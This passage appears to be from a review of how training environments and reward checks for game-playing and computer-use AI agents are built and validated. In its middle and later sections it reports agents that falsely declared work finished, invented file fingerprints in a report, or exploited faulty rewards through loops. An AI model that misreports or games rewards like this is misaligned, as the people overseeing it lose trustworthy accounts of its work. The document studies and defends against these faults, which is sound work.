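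Changing the Builder's model made a much larger difference. With Sol, 94 per cent of the tasks were correct before any reports. Reports didn't raise that figure, but they led to clearer control guides and more readable game states, which helped the Coding Player's programs complete 20 more tasks.

Of the 40 tasks that Terra left wrong, 31 were in four games, while 12 games had no errors. Tasks in the same game share the code that reads its state, so one mistake in that code can make all of them wrong. A developer with time to inspect 50 tasks should therefore check one in each of 50 games rather than five in each of ten.

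These errors remained after two agents had played the games and the Builder had made up to two rounds of repairs. Playtesting is good at exposing progress that fails to advance, because the player gets stuck. A player has less reason to suspect a fault when a task is too easy to complete, though such faults are more dangerous in training.

At Terra's error rate, about 950 of the collection's 3,436 tasks would be wrong, and at Sol's, about 210. The true number may be lower, because a game enters the full collection only when it has no outstanding reports. People reviewed all 287 tasks in the 50 games set aside for testing and found no errors. But with Sol as the Builder, 3 of the 20 rebuilt games contained at least one error, and at that rate a set of 50 games would have no errors only about once in 3,000 times. The test games may be cleaner, or the reviewers may have missed errors that the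 auditor, which traced each variable back through the game, would have caught.

### Progress as a weight on training examples

Jiang and colleagues used their progress measure to choose examples for imitation instead of using it as a reward for reinforcement learning. The two players recorded 15,700 attempts, or 307 hours of play. Much of any recording consists of waiting, wandering and recovering from mistakes, so the researchers gave each action a weight:

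$$w_t \propto \rho_t \cdot \max(1, c_t)$$

The credit $c_t$ is between 1.5 and 3 for the last three actions in the five seconds before progress rises. The penalty $\rho_t$ is 0 for the final actions of a failed attempt and 0.35 for repeated actions that bring no progress. A program then converts each action's weight into a number of copies in the training data. An action with a weight of 1.5 appears once and has a 50% chance of appearing a second time. The program also reduces the share of games with very long recordings.

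Qwen3.5-9B's progress rose from 14.3 to 31.2 per cent on the 50 held-out games and from 30.0 to 53.1 per cent on GameWorld after training on this data. These gains combine the effects of the recordings, the weighting and "thinking" (the model's written reasoning before it acts). Other runs help separate these effects.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Held-out games | GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | 16.2% | 28.7% |
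| Trained on unweighted examples, thinking off | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| Trained on weighted examples, thinking off | 28.6% | 33.9% |
| Untrained, thinking on | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on weighted examples, thinking on | 31.2% | 53.1% |

With thinking off, imitating the recordings added 7.7 points on the held-out games, and weighting the same number of examples added another 4.7. On GameWorld, imitation added 2.4 points and weighting added another 2.8. For a smaller four-billion-parameter model, weighting added 2.5 points on the held-out games and 1.4 on GameWorld.

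All four comparisons favour weighting, but the differences are close to the noise. Four runs of the 9B model with different random seeds averaged 26.4 per cent on the held-out games, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the 28.6 in the table came from a fairly lucky run. The unweighted examples were also not balanced between games, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the gain on GameWorld appears only with thinking enabled. Thinking added 1.3 points before training and 19.2 points after. Jiang and colleagues did not test a model trained on unweighted examples with thinking enabled, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the weighting.

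More data also improved both models. The first 100,000 examples raised the 9B model from 16.2 to 21.2 per cent on the held-out games, and the full 1.56 million raised it to 28.6. The smaller model gained 8.5 points from the first 100,000 examples and only 2.2 from the rest. On GameWorld, the 9B model reached 38.0 per cent when trained only on the Coding Player's recordings, but adding the VLM Player's recordings lowered this to 33.9.

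Using progress as a weight limits the damage from a faulty measure. If the measure falsely shows a rise in progress, a few recorded actions are copied at most three times each. In reinforcement learning, an agent that found the same fault could exploit it in every episode.

### Checking tasks in ordinary software

Spreadsheets and medical imaging programs have no built-in score, so training an agent on them requires checks written for each task. Aggarwal and colleagues built environments for 200 applications, with 12,103 tasks. One coding agent installs a program, fills it with realistic data and must provide screenshots and logs as evidence that it works. On its own, this agent often declared the work finished when the program still showed a setup screen or contained placeholder data, so a second agent audits the evidence. In a comparison on ten applications, a different model acting as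 auditor found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than the same model did when checking its own work, though most of these were fairly minor.

For each application, an expensive agent wrote five tasks and ran them, and a cheaper model used them as examples to write 75 more. About three quarters of the tasks passed the filters. With the examples, 88.9 per cent of the cheaper model's tasks began in the state that the instructions described, compared with 55.2 per cent without them.

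A vision-language model then judges each attempt against a checklist. If item *i* is worth $w_i$ points and $m_i$ is 1 when the judge finds it completed and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$V = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

The judge also gets answers that the agent being tested doesn't have. One task asks for an operator's total flight time in October 2023. The files that set up the task contain two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, so the judge gets the answer, 135 minutes, instead of having to work it out from the screen.

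A separate checklist covers cheating, and failing any item on it reduces the score to zero. In one run, an agent followed the right steps in a forensics program but invented the file fingerprints in its report. Across about 3,000 runs, the checklist flagged 21 high-scoring ones, 15 of them correctly.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three kinds of checker with human judgments of 60 attempts. The checklist matched the human judgments on 93.3 per cent of attempts, and a model asked for a simple pass or fail matched them on 81.7 per cent. Model-written scripts that inspected the final state matched them on only 43.3 per cent, mainly because the scripts could not read the files that the applications produced.

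Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, do rely on scripts written by a model, but they test each one before using it. An agent called the Generator prepares two copies of an environment, one in which the task is still to be done and one in which it is complete. Another agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It can't see the Generator's scripts, because it might otherwise write a check for the Generator's particular steps instead of the result. The system accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

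| Condition | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| The script for the starting state runs without errors | A task that cannot begin |
| The script for the completed state runs without errors | A supposed solution that does not work |
| The completed state earns 1 | A check that rejects correct work or cannot read the files |
| The starting state earns 0 | A check that rewards doing nothing |
| The reward code contains no forbidden shortcut | For example, points for a file that exists, whatever it contains |

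The third condition would catch scripts like those that failed in Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison, which may explain why the same approach worked better here. But a check can give the right answer in both of these states and still accept a wrong solution, so Wang and colleagues had several models review each task and a strong agent attempt it. They scored the attempts with both the reward function and a vision-language model, and sent the task back if the two scores differed too much. These filters removed about 4,400 of 36,500 tasks, or 12 per cent, and left 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. The checks still cover only the final state, so an agent that destroyed a document and recreated it would get the same reward as one that edited it carefully.

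Both collections improved the agents trained on them. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to imitate about 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. Its pass rate on their test tasks rose from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent, slightly above that of a model twice its size that lacked this training. Wang and colleagues trained two models with a short stage of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the smaller model rose from 54.5 to 62.1 per cent and the larger from 62.2 to 72.6. On WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 points.

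### What selection leaves out

Every collection keeps the tasks that its method can check. Qiu and colleagues required a score that changes often and suits differencing, which favours arcade games. Stories, open exploration and creative play seldom produce such a score. Progress measures allow more kinds of game, and Jiang and colleagues' test set includes strategy, card, adventure and role-playing games. Their Scout still rejects any "sandbox, toy, or wandering experience" without objective progress, as well as games whose goals take very long to reach and don't divide into parts.

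Recording narrows the selection further. Jiang and colleagues recorded 396 of the 518 games available for training and discarded the Coding Player's attempts at any task that none of its programs completed. Because the Coding Player supplied 88 per cent of the training examples, the data favours tasks that a program can solve.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow collection limits what agents learn. Aggarwal and colleagues trained models on a quarter or half of their applications. Compared with training on all 200, this produced 65 to 87 per cent of the improvement on the applications used in training, but only 22 to 27 per cent on applications the models had not practised.

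Wang and colleagues tested variety more directly. With 3,000 recordings, going from 10 environments to 80 brought a modest improvement. Doubling the recordings to 6,000 across the 80 environments brought a much larger one. They conclude that more recordings cannot replace variety, but they did not try 6,000 recordings in 10 environments, which is an important comparison for that claim.

Other results suggest that the type of training game matters less than one might expect. Training on 2048 alone improved play in every GameWorld category. Qiu and colleagues' model improved most in simulation games, even though its training scores probably came mostly from arcade games.

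None of these experiments measures whether agents become worse at exploration or creative play. Their benchmarks also consist of tasks with checkable targets, so they would miss such a loss. To detect it, researchers could train one model on games filtered by score and another on the same amount of play from unfiltered games, then have people judge both on open-ended tasks.

An agent that learns by imitating recorded play doesn't need a reward. Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Video normally doesn't show which buttons the player pressed, so they chose recordings with a small picture of the gamepad in a corner, where pressed buttons light up. A neural network reads the buttons from this picture and is right about 96 per cent of the time.

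The dataset also has selection effects, because people who display their gamepad mostly play action games. Action role-playing games make up 34.9 per cent of the hours and platform games 18.4 per cent, and 15 titles account for more than a third of the total. Magne and colleagues dropped every segment in which the player was inactive for more than half the time, because the model had learned to stay idle too often. That filter removed 45 per cent of the data, probably including much of the time players spent reading dialogue, looking around or planning.

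To test the benefit, Magne and colleagues left a game out of NitroGen's training data, then trained the model further on a limited amount of play from that game. It completed on average 10 per cent more tasks, in relative terms, than a model trained from scratch on the same play. The largest gain on one type of task was 52 per cent, which would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to 38. Magne and colleagues did not compare imitation with training on rewards, so these results don't show whether imitation produces broader skills. Imitation can preserve behaviour that scores don't measure, but the model copies poor play along with good play, and it needs some measure of success to improve on the people it imitates.

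### Tests before training

Most faults in a reward show up in a few cheap tests, which a developer can run on every environment before training.

| Test | Expected result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent: press nothing for a whole episode | No reward and no success | Points for waiting; a success check that accepts the starting state |
| Random agent: press random keys in many episodes | Little reward and almost no success | Dead controls; a task that succeeds by accident |
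| Known good playthrough: replay a recorded success | Rewards match the points on the screen, and success registers at the end | Wrong variable, misread number or missing bonus |
| Reset: restart after a high score | The same starting state and no reward from the restart | A previous score or saved item that carries over |
| Repeated-loop search: repeat short sequences of keys | The income soon stops | Points that an agent can collect for ever |
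| Human comparison: have people rank recorded attempts by progress | The score gives a similar order | A score that does not measure the goal |

The developer needs the playthrough to interpret the idle and random agents' results. If both agents earn nothing, the environment may be sound, or the score reader may always return zero. A successful playthrough that earns reward rules out the second explanation. Small rewards for the idle agent aren't always a sign of a fault. In an endless runner, for example, the developer should compare them with what a good player earns.

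Some of these tests are already routine. Wang and colleagues require the starting state to earn 0 and the completed state to earn 1, which covers part of what the idle-agent and playthrough tests check. Jiang and colleagues' automatic check resets every task twice.

The search for loops can be mostly mechanical. With four keys, there are 340 sequences of one to four presses. The host can repeat each sequence a hundred times from several saved positions and flag any that still earn points at the end. This would find a loop such as pacing between two tiles, but probably not the one in the CoastRunners lagoon, which takes skilful steering. The developer therefore also has to check the trained agent's best episodes for loops.

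The human comparison should include recordings of agents as well as people, since people may never try the behaviour that makes score and progress diverge. Because it is the only test in the table that takes much human time, a developer with a large collection could run the other five on every environment and use this one only on a random sample and on any environment where reward rises unusually fast during training.

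Even a low fault rate affects many environments in a large collection. If 5 per cent of 1,000 environments have faulty rewards, about 50 train the wrong behaviour. Suppose the tests catch 80 per cent of the faulty environments and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the sound ones. The developer then loses 19 sound environments and keeps 10 faulty ones among the remaining 941, so the fault rate falls to about 1 per cent.

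Those 50 environments would harm training in different ways. If a reader always outputs zero, every attempt has the same return, and an algorithm that compares attempts within a game learns nothing from that game. If opening a menu earns points, the agent learns to open menus. The second fault is easy to miss in the average reward across environments, because exploiting it raises the average. Separate reward curves for each environment would reveal it sooner.

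A random sample can show roughly how many faults remain. If 5 per cent of the environments were faulty, a thorough inspection of 60 would have a less than 5 per cent chance of finding no faults. It is better to sample games than individual tasks, since tasks from the same game tend to fail together.

### Licences and test games

Legal and practical restrictions also limit which applications a collection can include. Aggarwal and colleagues started with about 16,600 applications and found that only about 3,400 were free to use, ran without an online account and met their other technical requirements. When an important application failed, they substituted the closest one that passed. An agent may therefore learn a free alternative instead of the commercial program people use at work. Wang and colleagues avoided this restriction by having agents write imitations of 94 web applications, but the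 imitations leave out logins, network delays and rare server errors.

Developers don't gain the right to copy, alter or redistribute a game just because it is free to play. Only a small share of the games that Jiang and colleagues use have open-source licences. The researchers release their code, trained models and task descriptions, but not the games or the altered versions that the agents played. Anyone repeating the work has to obtain each game again, as with Gym Retro, and a game may have changed or disappeared by then. The licence is easiest to record when a game is first chosen, which is when the Scout records it.

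A fair test also requires separate training and test material, which can be divided in several ways. Aggarwal and colleagues divided their collection by task. A model graded the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 8. The researchers linked any pair graded 4 or higher and put each linked group entirely in either the training set or the test set. If task A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three stay together, even if A and C have little in common.

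This keeps near-copies of training tasks out of the test, but the same application can still appear in both the training and test sets. The results then show how well an agent handles new tasks in familiar software. The much smaller gains on unpractised applications show that performance in unfamiliar software can be very different.

Jiang and colleagues held out whole games, which is stricter, but related games can still be split between the training and test sets. Their training set includes Celeste Classic, and their test set includes Celeste Classic 2. One sequel among 50 games can't explain the overall gain, but the overlap is larger in Qiu and colleagues' study, where both sets include versions of Snake and Tetris. Developers could prevent this overlap by linking sequels, clones and games with the same rules before dividing the collection, much as Aggarwal and colleagues linked similar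 tasks.
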